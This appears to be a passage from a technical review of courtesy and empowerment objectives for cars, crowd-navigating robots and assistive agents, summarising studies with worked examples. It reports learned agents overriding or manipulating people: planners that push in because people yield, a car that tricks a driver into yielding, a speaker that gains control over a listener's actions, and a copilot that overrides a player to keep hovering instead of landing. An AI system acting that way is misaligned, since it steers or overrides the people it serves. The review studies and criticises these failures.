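In the grid version, whether a move counts as assertive or courteous depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose two agents stand in a lane, and the one on the left moves one square towards the other, leaving it five feasible moves. If the baseline was to stay put, the other agent would have had six, so the score is (6 − 5)/6, or 0.17, and the move counts as assertive. If the baseline was the same one-square move, the score is 0. If the baseline was to move two squares, the other agent would have had four, so the score is (4 − 5)/4, or −0.25, and the move counts as courteous.

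The lane merge shows what this means for a planner. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose that yielding leaves the other driver 12 feasible cells, pulling in ahead with a wide gap leaves 9, and cutting in leaves 3. If people expect the car to yield, the wide merge scores (12 − 9)/12 and the cut-in scores (12 − 3)/12. If people expect the car to merge, in a way that would leave 8 cells, the scores are different:

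| Car's action | Cells left to the driver | Score if the baseline is to yield (12 cells) | Score if the baseline is a merge (8 cells) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yield | 12 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Wide merge | 9 | 0.25 | −0.125 |
| Cut in | 3 | 0.75 | 0.625 |

The wide merge counts as assertive under one baseline and courteous under the other. If the score is used to assign responsibility, the choice of baseline determines whether the car did anything wrong.

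The effect on a planner is less obvious. The order of the three actions is the same in both columns, because with only one other driver the score always falls as the number of remaining cells rises. But losing one cell raises the score by 1/12 of a point with the first baseline and by 1/8 with the second.

Suppose the car loses no time if it cuts in, 1 second if it makes the wide merge and 4 seconds if it yields, and it minimises the time lost plus a weight $w$ times the score. With the yielding baseline, it cuts in if $w$ is below 2, makes the wide merge if $w$ is between 2 and 12, and yields if $w$ is above 12. With the merging baseline, it yields once $w$ is above 8. Treating merging as normal therefore makes this car *more* willing to yield, because the score then also credits the car for every cell beyond the expected 8.

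That result disappears if the planner counts only positive scores. Neither the wide merge nor yielding is then penalised under the merging baseline, and the car never yields, however high the weight. A designer must therefore decide whether to reward the car for giving other drivers room or only penalise it for taking room away, and this choice matters about as much as the choice of baseline.

If a planner adds up scores over time, rewarding generosity can encourage a car to crowd another driver and then ease off. George and colleagues don't describe this case, but it follows from their formula, and they acknowledge that the measure ignores the history that led to the current situation. Suppose the baseline is to hold speed, which would leave a driver 8 cells, but the car accelerates and leaves 4. It scores (8 − 4)/8, or 0.5. In the next window, holding the new speed would leave 4 cells,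 but the car eases off and leaves 8 again. It scores (4 − 8)/4, or −1. The total is −0.5, which counts as courteous. Counting only positive scores would remove the incentive.

In the grid version, George and colleagues require that nobody would collide if everyone followed their baselines, but many different sets of baselines meet this requirement. In 2025, they suggested that baselines could reflect the law, people's quick and intuitive reactions, or the default action of an automated system. These sources can give different baselines at an ordinary merge. George and colleagues call designing acceptable baselines an open challenge and want people from several fields to take part.

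### Choosing an action with the score

In the 2025 article, George and colleagues also test the measure as a guide to future actions. In a tangled encounter between eight agents, four have to keep moving out of each other's way to avoid gridlock. For one of these four, they try a grid of possible accelerations and compute that agent's score towards every other agent for each one.

Most accelerations are courteous to some agents and assertive to others, so the car needs a rule for combining the scores. It can minimise the average score, which lets one agent's gain offset another's loss, or the highest score, which protects the agent it restricts most. It can also choose the action that is most courteous to any single agent, or count how many agents it restricts. George and colleagues report that these rules can select vastly different actions, so using this objective still requires a choice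 about whose room to prioritise.

The demonstration assumes that the agent predicts everyone else's actions perfectly. The agent also gets no reward for its own progress, so the demonstration doesn't show how the measure would work in a car that has to reach a destination. The full calculation is too slow to run in real time. George and colleagues propose using its results to train a faster model, or adding the score to the cost function of an existing planner.

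Some planners already include a term for responsibility. George and colleagues describe one family that derives the term from traffic rules, physical limits and the risk to other road users, and another that learns from driving data how far each road user should deviate from its preferred path to make room. But neither counts the actions left to the other driver, and in 2025 George and colleagues still called responsibility-aware planning promising and under-explored. The support for putting FeAR in a car's cost function therefore comes from demonstrations like the one with eight agents, not from a car that has driven with it.

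### Courtesy as a cost to the other driver

The courtesy term of Sun and colleagues is closer to what the driver minds. Its exact form is

$$C^{\text{court}} = \max\{0,\; C_H - C_H^{\text{alt}}\}$$

where $C_H$ is the driver's cost given what the car does, including such things as lost speed, discomfort and danger, and $C_H^{\text{alt}}$ is the lowest cost the driver could have had in some alternative situation. The car adds this term, times a weight, to its own cost. It gets no credit for making the driver better off than the alternative. Sun and colleagues justify this with prospect theory, a psychological model in which people feel losses more strongly than gains.

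In Sun and colleagues' simulated lane change, a car without the courtesy term pulls in close and the human driver brakes. As the weight on courtesy rises, the car leaves a larger gap, until the driver can keep a steady speed. If the driver starts slightly faster, the courteous car slows and merges behind. Sun and colleagues also found that including courtesy brought predicted trajectories closer to those of real drivers in NGSIM, a set of recorded traffic data, so human drivers probably weigh something similar.

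The alternative situation has the same role here as the baseline action in FeAR. Sun and colleagues tried three alternatives, in which the car is absent, does everything it can to help the driver, or carries on as before. For the lane change, all three give the same result. The results differ when a human driver wants to turn right and the car is approaching from the left. If the car is absent or fully helpful in the alternative, the driver could turn at once, so a courteous car slows down and lets them go. If the car carries on as before, the driver would have had to wait anyway, so a car that is courteous by this measure goes first, because that leaves the driver no worse off.

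The courtesy term and FeAR can also rate the same manoeuvre differently. If a driver only wants to hold speed, a merge that stops them from speeding up doesn't raise their cost, so the courtesy term is 0, while FeAR counts the lost cells. If a merge removes only one cell out of twelve, but it is the one the driver was about to use, FeAR is only 0.08 even though the cost to the driver may be high. The courtesy term handles this second case better, but Sun and colleagues assume that the car knows the driver's cost function.

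### How a considerate planner came to push in

Ren, Elliott and colleagues (2019), in *How Shall I Drive?*, tried a different kind of consideration, and their result is a warning for anyone who adds such a term to a planner. They define *social gracefulness* by the gap between what the car does and what the other driver would like it to do. The car estimates how aggressive the driver is, and also how aggressive the driver thinks the car is, and works out from this which motion of the car would suit the driver best. Writing $m_R$ for the car's motion, $m_H$ for the driver's response and $m_R^{H}$ for the motion the driver would like from the car, the objective is roughly

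$$\min_{m_R}\; \mathbb{E}\big[f(m_R, m_H)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert m_R^{H} - m_R\rVert^2\big]$$

The function $f$ is the car's own loss from danger and delay, and $\beta$ is the weight on gracefulness. The average in the left-hand term uses the driver's predicted response to the car's motion, as Sadigh and colleagues' influence-aware planner does.

Ren and colleagues simulated an unaggressive car and an unaggressive driver reaching an intersection from different roads. When each only reacted to the other, both alternated between going and hesitating, and neither got through. When the car planned for the driver's response but had no gracefulness term, it got through by tricking the driver into believing it was aggressive. With a gracefulness weight of 0.1, the car reached the crossing slightly ahead of the driver, "gently forcing [the driver] to yield". The paper presents these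 passive-aggressive motions as more sophisticated behaviour.

An objective that includes the driver's wishes can still do this, partly because it keeps a self-interested term that depends on how the driver responds. When gracefulness has a low weight, the car gains more from the driver yielding than it loses in gracefulness.

The other part is the form of the penalty, which depends on how far the car's motion is from the one the driver wants and not on who goes first. Since the penalty is a squared distance, the car can avoid most of it by moving only part of the way. If the driver wants the car to stay still, the penalty is 25 for moving 5 units and 9 for moving 3. Slowing from 5 to 3 removes almost two-thirds of the penalty, and the car may still get there first. In the simulations, adding the term cut the measured gap by nearly half, from 58.3 to 31.2 thousandths, but the driver still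 had to yield.

The car took the right of way at weights of 0.05 and 0.10, and the driver took it at 0.15 and above. As the weight increased and the car became more considerate, the time until each party did what the other expected rose from 43 steps at the lowest weight to 57 at a weight of 0.5, then fell to 20 at 0.7. Ren and colleagues attribute the slow middle range to confusion, because the car is graceful but not graceful enough for the driver to understand what it is doing. The test used one simulated driver at one intersection, so these specific weights mean little for real roads.

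Counting options would have helped prevent the pushing in one respect. A driver's FeAR total covers everything the driver could do, so within a given window the car can improve its score only by leaving more room, not by getting the driver to brake. But a car that needs to make progress would still have a self-interested term beside the score, and if that term includes the driver's predicted response, the car can still gain by making the driver brake. In the merge example, the car cuts in whenever the weight on the options term is below 2, so a designer who sets the weight too low will get the same behaviour that Ren and colleagues got.

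### What the count misses

FeAR gives every cell the same weight, so braking hard counts for as much as easing off the accelerator. Suppose two merges each leave a driver 6 of 12 cells, so both score 0.5. All 6 cells are comfortable after the first merge, but only 2 are after the second, and the rest are hard braking or swerving. If 8 of the original 12 cells were comfortable and FeAR counted only those, the first merge would score 0.25 and the second 0.75. George and colleagues' formula allows this kind of change because it works with any definition of a feasible action, and they mention excluding near-collisions and violations of traffic rules.

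Even the equal weighting depends on how one draws the cells. George and colleagues divide accelerations evenly by size and by direction. On a map of all possible accelerations, the cells form rings around zero, and the outer cells are larger. A cell for 4 to 5 metres per second squared covers nine times the area of a cell for 0 to 1 in the same direction, but both count equally. Dividing the map into equal squares would give hard manoeuvres much more weight, so changing only the grid could change a merge's score.

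The measure also treats road users as points that can accelerate in any direction, which suits pedestrians better than cars. A car cannot move sideways, and its options depend on which way it faces. Shavit gives an exact example from parking. In one scene with a fixed car, bay and starting position, a driver with unlimited corrections (changes between forward and reverse) can keep up to half a metre of clearance, whether backing in or driving in nose first. With only one correction, the driver can keep at least 0.44 metres when backing in, but no more than about 0.17 when driving in nose first. So a car that stops where it leaves room for only one correction may take the bay away from a driver going in nose first but not from one backing in. Counting single accelerations over a short window would not capture this difference, because parking takes a sequence of them.

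An option counts toward the score even if the driver doesn't know about it. George and colleagues deliberately leave out what people believe and consider only what an observer could see. In Gibson and Crooks's terms, they measure the real field rather than the perceived one. A driver who has not noticed that the left lane is clear will brake as if it were occupied, but the car that pulled in front still gets full credit for leaving that lane open.

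Leaving more room is not always helpful, either. Ren and colleagues mention a Waymo car that got stuck at an intersection because human drivers kept edging forward, which it interpreted as wanting to go first. Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023), in *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*, describe a similar standstill, in which one car offers the right of way and the other doesn't take it. They studied recorded left turns across oncoming traffic and found that human drivers sometimes act competitively in order to coordinate. FeAR measures only the options that a firm move takes away from the other driver, and not how the move helps by making clear who is going first.

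People may also change how they drive once they learn what to expect from these cars. Zhao and colleagues report a concern that drivers will gradually start to bully cars that always cooperate. If Gibson and Crooks were right about brakes, drivers could also get used to the extra room and, without meaning to take advantage, use it up by going faster or following more closely. Testing this would take repeated encounters with real drivers, because the simulated road users in these studies don't learn new habits from one encounter to the next.

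## Do robots that protect people's room to move disturb them less?

A robot crossing a busy hall has much the same choice as a merging car. It can head straight for its destination and leave people to step aside, or it can let them pass. In *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Van der Heiden, Mirus and van Hoof (2020) trained a simulated robot to cross a crowd using reinforcement learning, in which a machine tries out actions and comes to favour those that bring more reward. Part of the robot's reward was the empowerment of the people around it, a measure of the options open to them.

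### How the robot estimates people's empowerment

The robot needs a model of what each person could do next and how that would change the person's situation. Van der Heiden and colleagues represent this situation with an *occupancy map*, a grid centred on the person. Each cell records whether someone is there and, if so, their speed and direction. The person's action is a velocity, and the outcome is the map one time step later.

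Exact empowerment would require a calculation over every possible step and every possible map. The robot uses a variational estimate instead, which replaces a probability that is too hard to compute with an approximation and then improves the approximation. Three neural networks share the work. The first proposes steps the person might take, and the second predicts the map that would follow. The third sees the maps from before and after, and guesses which step led from one to the other. The estimate is

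$$\hat I = \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(u_t \mid z_t, z_{t+1}) - \log_2 \omega(u_t \mid z_t)\big]$$

where $z_t$ is the map, $u_t$ is the step, $\omega$ is the probability with which the first network proposes that step, and $q$ is the probability the third network gives it after seeing both maps.

Suppose the first network proposes four steps equally often. If each leads to a different map, the third network can identify the step with certainty, and the estimate is log₂ 1 − log₂ ¼, or 2 bits. If the robot has blocked the person so that all four steps end in the same place, the third network can do no better than give each step a probability of ¼, and the estimate is 0. Bad guesses can only lower the estimate, as long as the second network predicts the maps correctly. So a low estimate may mean that the person has few options or that the third network guesses badly.

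The map also determines which steps count as different options, and it shows only who is near the person. Someone walking alone would have an empty map whichever way they stepped, so their exact empowerment would be 0 bits even though nothing is in their way. Van der Heiden and colleagues don't discuss this case, which may matter little when several people cross the same small space.

The robot's total reward mixes the estimate with a reward for its own task:

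$$R_t = (1-\beta)\,\hat I_t + \beta\,R_{t,e}$$

The task reward $R_{t,e}$ is 1 when the robot reaches its goal and −0.25 when it hits someone. Coming within 0.2 metres of a person incurs a penalty of up to about 0.1. Van der Heiden and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.25, which gives empowerment a weight of 0.75. It is hard to tell from these settings how much empowerment counted, because the robot receives the empowerment reward at every step and the reward for arriving only once. The paper's rule for updating the robot's value estimates also adds the task reward and empowerment without the weights.

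### What happened to the crowd

Each simulated run had one robot and five people. The people followed a fixed avoidance rule called ORCA, under which everyone chooses a velocity that avoids collisions, assuming that others will do their share of the avoiding. The robot first learned from demonstrations of the same rule, then trained for 10,000 runs and was tested in 500 scenarios.

Its main rival was SARL, a learned planner with a similar task reward but no empowerment term. By the usual measures the two were nearly equal. Both reached the goal in 99% of runs, almost never hit anyone, and came uncomfortably close to people equally often. The difference appeared when van der Heiden and colleagues measured how long the people took to reach their own destinations. They also tested a robot that the simulated people could not see:

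| Robot | Robot's time (s) | People's time (s) | Distance between robot and people (m) | Robot's jerk (m/s³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for people's empowerment | 10.9 | 9.1 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| SARL | 10.6 | 10.7 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Invisible to people | 11.5 | 9.1 | 0.85 | 0.73 |

The robot with the empowerment reward took 0.3 seconds longer than SARL, but people took 1.6 seconds (15%) less. It also moved more smoothly, with a third less jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). People ignored the invisible robot, so the 9.1 seconds they took in that condition is their time with no robot to avoid. They took the same time around the robot with the empowerment reward, so on average it didn't measurably delay them.

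SARL had learned that people avoid it. It wasn't rewarded for making people move, but going straight through the crowd was quicker because people made way. Sadigh and colleagues' car learned to cut in for the same reason, though it used an explicit model of the driver, while SARL learned by trial and error.

In one run that van der Heiden and colleagues describe, SARL overtook two people, forced a third to change course, and arrived after 9.2 seconds, when only two of the five people had reached their destinations. In the same scene, the other robot waited for three people to pass and arrived after 10.5 seconds, by which time all five had finished. On average, it kept barely more distance from people than SARL did, so people probably saved time because of when it moved rather than how much space it left.

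These are averages with no measure of spread, and the comparison omits an obvious alternative, a robot penalised directly for delaying people. Delay would have been easy to calculate because everyone in the simulation had one fixed destination. If that robot had done as well, the result would support rewarding considerate behaviour in general but give no particular reason to prefer empowerment.

### What thirty participants thought

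Van der Heiden and colleagues also had 30 people try the robots in an interactive simulator. Each participant controlled one figure, which started at a right angle to the robot and had to cross its path. When the figure reached its goal, the participant rated the robot's social performance from 1 to 10. The robot with the empowerment reward got the highest ratings.

Van der Heiden and colleagues compared the ratings using a one-way repeated-measures analysis of variance, which tests whether average ratings differ between robots by more than chance would explain when the same people rate each one. The result, F(2, 27) = 13.485 with p < 0.01, means that at least one robot's ratings differed from the others. They report no tests between pairs of robots, so the result doesn't establish that their robot beat SARL in particular.

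The numbers in brackets, 2 and 27, are also odd. If 30 people had each rated three robots, the usual form of this test would give 2 and 58. The reported numbers would fit three separate groups of ten people, so it is unclear how many ratings the result is based on.

Participants gave the planner from the invisible condition a median rating no higher than SARL's. It started moving away before the participant had moved at all. Participants evidently wanted something more than as much space as possible, which is consistent with the standstills at junctions where a car's caution leaves everyone waiting.

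Someone moving a figure on a screen can't get hurt and isn't late for anything, so these ratings are weak evidence about how people would feel in a corridor with a real robot. The simulated crowd followed the same avoidance rule, ORCA, in training and in all 500 tests, so the robot may have learned when ORCA walkers turn or slow down, and people who walk differently might not get the same benefit.

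In *PopNavShift*, Tan, Zheng and colleagues (2026) show that the choice of simulated crowd can change how robot planners rank. They had a language model answer questions about robot encounters as 600 fictional people, and converted the answers into walking styles. They then ran three planners through 7,488 simulated encounters and measured each pedestrian's delay relative to a matching run with no robot. Giving 202 of the fictional people a deadline, with nothing else changed, reversed 8.6% of the rankings between planners by the robot's travel time and 22.4% of those by pedestrians' average delay.

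The comparison of 9.1 with 10.7 seconds is the less stable kind of ranking. Tan and colleagues tested no planners with an options objective, and their pedestrians were simulated too, so there is no specific reason to expect SARL to come out ahead in another crowd. But a test with only one kind of pedestrian can't rule that out.

### Using empowerment to grade other planners

Baddam, Chalaki and colleagues (2025), in *In Search of a Lost Metric*, used a similar map and set of networks to evaluate planners whose rewards didn't include empowerment. They compared ORCA, SARL, the general-purpose learning algorithm SAC, and a robot that drove in a straight line at constant speed. They ran each planner 500 times in a crowd of ORCA walkers who all crossed a circle to the opposite side.

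People's estimated empowerment fell as they converged on the centre, recovered after they passed it, and was lower in larger crowds. Baddam and colleagues argue that estimated empowerment is more informative than a standard discomfort measure, which stays at zero until someone gets too close and then spikes. Average empowerment also differed between planners by far more than chance would explain. SAC and the straight-line robot each differed significantly from all the others, but Baddam and colleagues report no significant difference between ORCA and SARL.

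Differences in empowerment scores don't necessarily show which planner treats people better. In these tests a collision ended the run, and the score was averaged only over the time before it, so a robot that crashed into someone did not necessarily score badly. Baddam and colleagues acknowledge that planners with low success rates can score higher on empowerment. The straight-line robot succeeded in only 5% of its runs. SARL succeeded in 44%, compared with 99% in the study by van der Heiden and colleagues, although both studies used versions of the same simulator, so a planner's results evidently depend a great deal on the set-up.

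Much of the drop at the centre must also come from people crowding each other. Unlike FeAR, this score has no baseline, so it can't separate the robot's effect from the crowd's. On the empty map, exact empowerment would be lowest for a person with nobody in range, but the estimates rise as the crowd thins out. The networks may therefore be measuring crowding rather than empowerment. Nobody asked pedestrians how free they felt, and Baddam and colleagues call for user studies to test whether the score matches people's perceptions.

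### Rewarding machines for affecting each other

In the crowd study, only the robot learned. When agents learn together, they can come to rely on each other's habits and fail when a partner does something new. In *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Social Empowerment for Coordination and Communication*, van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2020) tried to prevent this with two versions of an extra reward for *social empowerment*, which measures how much the agents could affect one another or their shared surroundings.

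*Transfer empowerment* is the most information that one agent's action could carry about another agent's next action:

$$\mathcal{E}^{k\to j}(s_t) = \max_{\omega^k} I\big(A^j_{t+1};\, A^k_t \mid s_t\big)$$

This channel ends at agent $j$'s decisions, rather than at the other agent's sensors as in Salge and Polani's channel of the same name, so its capacity is high only if agent $j$ reliably reacts to agent $k$. *Joint empowerment* measures the channel from all the agents' actions together to the next state, and takes less computation because it doesn't treat every pair separately.

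In one test, three agents had to spread out over three landmarks. They succeeded in 95.9% of runs with joint empowerment and 80.5% with MADDPG, a standard method for training agents together. Joint empowerment also cut the collision rate from 53.3% to 13.3%. In another test, with three simulated cars sharing a road, it cut the collision rate from 12.7% to 5.6% at junctions and from 31.9% to 12.4% among obstacles. The cars reacted earlier and gave way to each other.

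This is encouraging for fleets of machines, but a joint score measures the group as a whole, so it can rise while one member loses options. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) examines this problem for people.

Transfer empowerment has a more basic problem as a way of protecting people, because it rewards influence over someone's decisions whether or not the resulting reaction is good. In a follow-up, *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions* (2022), van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues trained a "speaker" that knew the target and a "listener" that had to reach it. On the hardest task, the reward cut the rate at which the listener hit obstacles from 60.3% to 26.6%. On the simplest task, it left the listener almost twice as far from the target. The speaker also gained nearly perfect control over the listener's movements.

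When the speaker and listener are two programs with the same goal, the speaker's control over the listener is good coordination. If the speaker were a machine and the listener a person, the same reward would favour a machine whose signals the person reliably obeyed, which is close to rewarding the machine for steering the person. The 2020 paper describes cooperation with humans as unexplored.

### Trials with physical robots

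No published trial from 2025 or 2026 appears to have rewarded a physical robot, or a car in real traffic, for the options it left people. Some recent work on movement uses empowerment, but it rewards the machine for its own empowerment. In *C-STEP*, Daubt and Redder (2026) gave a simulated drone a reward that grows with the space it could reach without a collision, and its success rate rose from 82% to as much as 99%. *Decentralized Traffic Flow Optimization Through Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) makes simulated cars maximise their own empowerment to reduce traffic jams. A machine with such a goal can gain room by taking it from people. In their crowd study, van der Heiden and colleagues warn that an agent seeking its own empowerment will try to push others away.

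Researchers do test robots around people, but with other aims. *Look Further* (Shiba, Obata and colleagues, 2026) studied a delivery robot in a residential hallway with 42 participants, and found that people had a better impression of its movement when it changed lanes more than eight metres before meeting them. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) tests motion that signals which side the robot will pass on, and *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (2026) examines how much predicting where people are going helps a robot. A robot with an options reward could be tested in a hallway like the one in *Look Further*. Timing people's walks with and without the robot would directly check whether it still causes them no delay when they don't all follow the same rule.

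## Can an assistant help without knowing what the person wants?

A robot crossing a hall can treat people well by keeping out of their way. An assistant has to do something useful for someone, and researchers have mostly assumed that it must first work out what the person wants. An assistant that uses goal inference typically starts with a list of possible goals and a human model that predicts how a person with each goal would act. After each action $a$, it updates the probability of each goal $g$ by Bayes' rule:

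$$P(g \mid a) \;\propto\; P(a \mid g)\,P(g)$$

A goal gains probability if it makes the action more likely than the other goals on the list do.

This goes wrong when the real goal is missing from the list. Suppose a robot opens doors for someone in a hall who wants to go to the garden, but the robot's list contains only the kitchen and the garage. The human model gives each step towards the garden a probability of 0.2 if the person wants the kitchen and 0.1 if they want the garage. Both are lower than the 0.25 for someone stepping at random in one of four directions, so neither goal explains the steps well. But Bayes' rule only compares the listed goals with each other, so each step doubles the odds in favour of the kitchen. After five steps the robot assigns the kitchen a probability of 97% and opens the kitchen door instead of the garden door.

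Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, proposed leaving out the inference. Their method, Assistance via Empowerment, trains the assistant by reinforcement learning with an extra term in its reward:

$$R = R_{\text{original}} + c_{\text{emp}}\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$$

The original reward covers whatever the assistant should do regardless of the person's goal, such as avoiding collisions. $\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}$ is the assistant's estimate of the person's empowerment, and $c_{\text{emp}}$ is its weight.

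In one illustration, a robot controls four doors. Door A is too small for the person, B and C lead to different places, and D leads to the same place as C. The person wants C, but a robot that infers the wrong goal opens only B. A robot that maximises the person's empowerment opens both B and C, since also opening A or D would not increase that empowerment.

Du and colleagues also point out that knowing the goal doesn't determine how to help. If heavy objects block a hallway, a robot could clear a path or carry the person to the far end. Both get the person there, but clearing the path scores higher on the empowerment term because a person being carried has no control over where they go.

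### A cheap stand-in for empowerment

Computing empowerment is too slow for an assistant that has to learn while a person is using it, so Du and colleagues used a proxy. The software simulates a handful of random action sequences from the current state and treats a higher variance in their end points as higher empowerment.

The proxy was tested on a simulated pendulum whose empowerment was already known. The proxy and the known empowerment both peaked when the pendulum was upright, where a small push can send it either way, and were low when it had little energy.

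Variance, though, measures how far apart the outcomes are rather than how many there are. If a person can reach only two places, 10 metres apart, the variance is 25 and the empowerment is 1 bit. If they can reach five places in a row, 1 metre apart, the variance falls to 2 but the empowerment rises to 2.32 bits. Random disturbances also add to the spread, so the proxy can be higher in a gusty spot even if the person has no more control there. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the proxy assumes the noise is small and about the same everywhere.

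### Freeing someone who is boxed in

In the first experiment, heavy blocks trapped a simulated person on a grid. The person always tried to move straight towards a goal. The assistant could move the blocks and see where everything was except the goal. In one scenario, two blocks shut the person into a corner; in the other, four blocks surrounded them at the centre. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with random goals, and counted a trial as a failure if the person hadn't reached the goal after 1,000 steps. The step counts in the table are averages over successful trials only.

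| Assistant | Success, corner | Steps, corner | Success, centre | Steps, centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two goals listed, including the right one | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two goals listed, both wrong | 92% | 4.51 | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every square listed | 90% | 4.35 | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment | 100% | 5.24 | 100% | 4.8 |
| Empowerment proxy | 99% | 8.79 | 100% | 6.71 |
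| Assistant that knows the goal | 100% | 4.1 | 100% | 1.91 |

With a short, correct list, goal inference was the best method that wasn't given the goal. At the centre, the person needed almost twice as many steps with the empowerment assistant. But when the list was wrong or very long, goal inference left the person stranded in about half of the trials, while the empowerment assistant always got them out.

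In the failed trials, the assistant was mistaken or unsure about the goal and moved a block on top of it. The person walked up to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no new evidence, so it left the block there until time ran out. An empowerment assistant would move such a block, because the block restricts the person standing next to it.

This is partly a weakness of the particular assistant Du and colleagues built. The long list contained every square, so the right goal was always on it. A planner that accounted for what it could still learn might have kept blocks off squares the person could want, or tried moving a block when the person stopped beside it. The scenarios also favour empowerment, because a trapped person needs much the same help whatever their goal is. Du and colleagues chose them because help matters most when the person is trapped.

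### A copilot for a difficult landing

The second experiment was the first to test the idea with real users. They played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires a main thruster and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags. The game tests *shared autonomy*, in which a person and a machine control the same device. A copilot program receives the player's command and can replace it only when it predicts that the best alternative would do better by more than a set margin.

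Du and colleagues compared two copilots that were both rewarded for landing at the right site. Neither could see where the site was, but both had a record of the player's last 20 commands, which could reveal it. One copilot was also rewarded for the empowerment proxy, with a weight of 0.001. The study therefore tests what an empowerment term adds to an assistant that can already guess at the goal, not how well an assistant does with no information about the goal.

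The first tests used simulated pilots. When the pilot chose a wrong action 30% of the time, the craft landed in 11.6% of attempts without a copilot, 8.5% with the ordinary copilot and 30.7% with the empowerment copilot. When the pilot tended to repeat its last action, the two copilots did about equally well, at 38.4% and 37.3%.

Then 20 people played 50 games with each copilot, half starting with each. They landed successfully in 33% of games with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the ordinary one (p < 0.0001). The empowerment copilot had learned to slow and steady the craft, without anyone programming it to. The ordinary copilot sometimes swung the craft away from where the player was steering. This is good evidence that the extra term helped, at least in this game. But the comparison doesn't include people flying without a copilot, so it doesn't show how many of the successful landings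 they could have managed alone.

Participants also rated their agreement, from 1 to 7, with the statement that they had sufficient control over the lander. The average was 4.7 with the empowerment copilot and 3.6 with the other (p = 0.025). But the survey had seven such statements, and testing more statements makes it likelier that at least one will show a difference by chance. Du and colleagues corrected for this by multiplying the p-values by seven, which raised the one for control to 0.175, so the difference was no longer significant. The only difference that remained significant was that participants found parts of the task easier with the empowerment copilot. The study therefore shows that people succeeded more often, but not that they felt more in control, though with 20 participants it could easily have missed a real difference.

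Comments from participants suggest why the copilot might help people without making them feel more in control. It made the craft steadier partly by giving them less control over the side thrusters. Other research suggests that help can even reduce the feeling of control. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), 24 people picked up objects with a robot arm, and their sense that they were the ones acting weakened as the robot pursued the goal more independently.

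When Du and colleagues gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and kept the craft hovering instead of letting it land. Hovering scores higher on empowerment because a craft in the air can reach far more places than one on the ground. Suppose that landing earns 100 points once, and that hovering earns an empowerment proxy score of 50 at each of 1,000 steps. With a weight of 0.001, hovering for the whole game adds 50 points, so landing is better. With a weight of 0.01, it adds 500 points, so the copilot does best by never landing, even though the player wants to land.

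Du and colleagues found the weight of 0.001 by trying values between 0.00001 and 10 and comparing how often the simulated pilots landed. They could do this because they knew the players wanted to land. A designer who didn't know what people wanted couldn't choose the weight this way.

### Learning from what the person's actions change

The proxy needs a simulator, and a few random action sequences reveal less in more complicated surroundings. Myers and colleagues addressed this in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which introduced effective empowerment, the information that a person's actual actions carry about later states. Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR) estimates it from recorded interaction, using compact descriptions of which states tend to follow from the present one.

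ESR trains three neural networks, each of which outputs a list of numbers:

- The first takes the current state, the assistant's action and the person's action.
- The second takes the state and the assistant's action, but not the person's.
- The third takes a later state.

Training makes the first two outputs match the third when the later state really followed, and not when it comes from some other moment. The software then measures how much better the match is when it includes the person's action. Apart from a constant, this difference estimates

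$$r = \log_2 \frac{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R, a^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s, a^R)}$$

where $s$ is the current state, $a^R$ and $a^H$ are the actions of the assistant and the person, and $s^+$ is the later state. If the person's step makes a later position four times as likely as it was without knowledge of the step, the reward is 2 bits. If the assistant has boxed the person in, the step changes nothing and the reward is 0. Averaged over many moments, the reward is the mutual information in effective empowerment. The assistant learns to increase its total over time, and a version that considered only the next reward did far worse.

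Myers and colleagues first repeated the block-moving test with more blocks. With two blocks, ESR did about as well as Assistance via Empowerment, though it learned more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, ESR earned much more reward, while Assistance via Empowerment did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Goal inference also failed on all but the easiest version.

They then tried Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The "human" cook was a program trained to imitate a player, and the assistant passed it ingredients and dishes. The scores below are average rewards in three kitchens:

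| Kitchen | ESR | Reward inference | Assistance via Empowerment | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR beat the random assistant by 21% to 40%. The method that tried to infer the cook's reward performed about as well as the random assistant in two kitchens and much worse in the third, so the comparison is weak evidence of how ESR would perform against goal inference that works.

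In one run, ESR waited for the cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added a second onion to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full and finishing it might have produced a meal sooner. This gave the cook's choice of pot more effect, which is what the objective rewards.

These tests used only simulated people, and Myers and colleagues acknowledge that real people may behave differently. The method also requires the assistant to see the person's actions and learn by trial and error alongside them. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a related objective to language models that help people write code.

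### When does more influence mean more reward?

Myers and colleagues also prove a theorem that links effective empowerment, $\mathcal{E}$, to how well the person does:

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\,J \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad J \;\ge\; \frac{e}{\beta}\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}$$

$J$ is the person's average reward over all the goals they might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks better actions over worse ones, and $e$ is the constant 2.718... If $\beta$ is 10 and effective empowerment is 0.25, the average reward is at least 0.14.

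The argument is that, over a long enough time, a person's action and a distant future state are connected mainly because the person's goal influences both. So the action can carry information about that future only if people with different goals act differently. They do so only if some actions serve each goal better than others, which means that people can earn some reward.

The theorem guarantees a minimum for the person's reward. An assistant that raises effective empowerment raises that minimum, but the person's actual reward could still fall as long as it stays above the minimum. The guarantee also depends on four assumptions.

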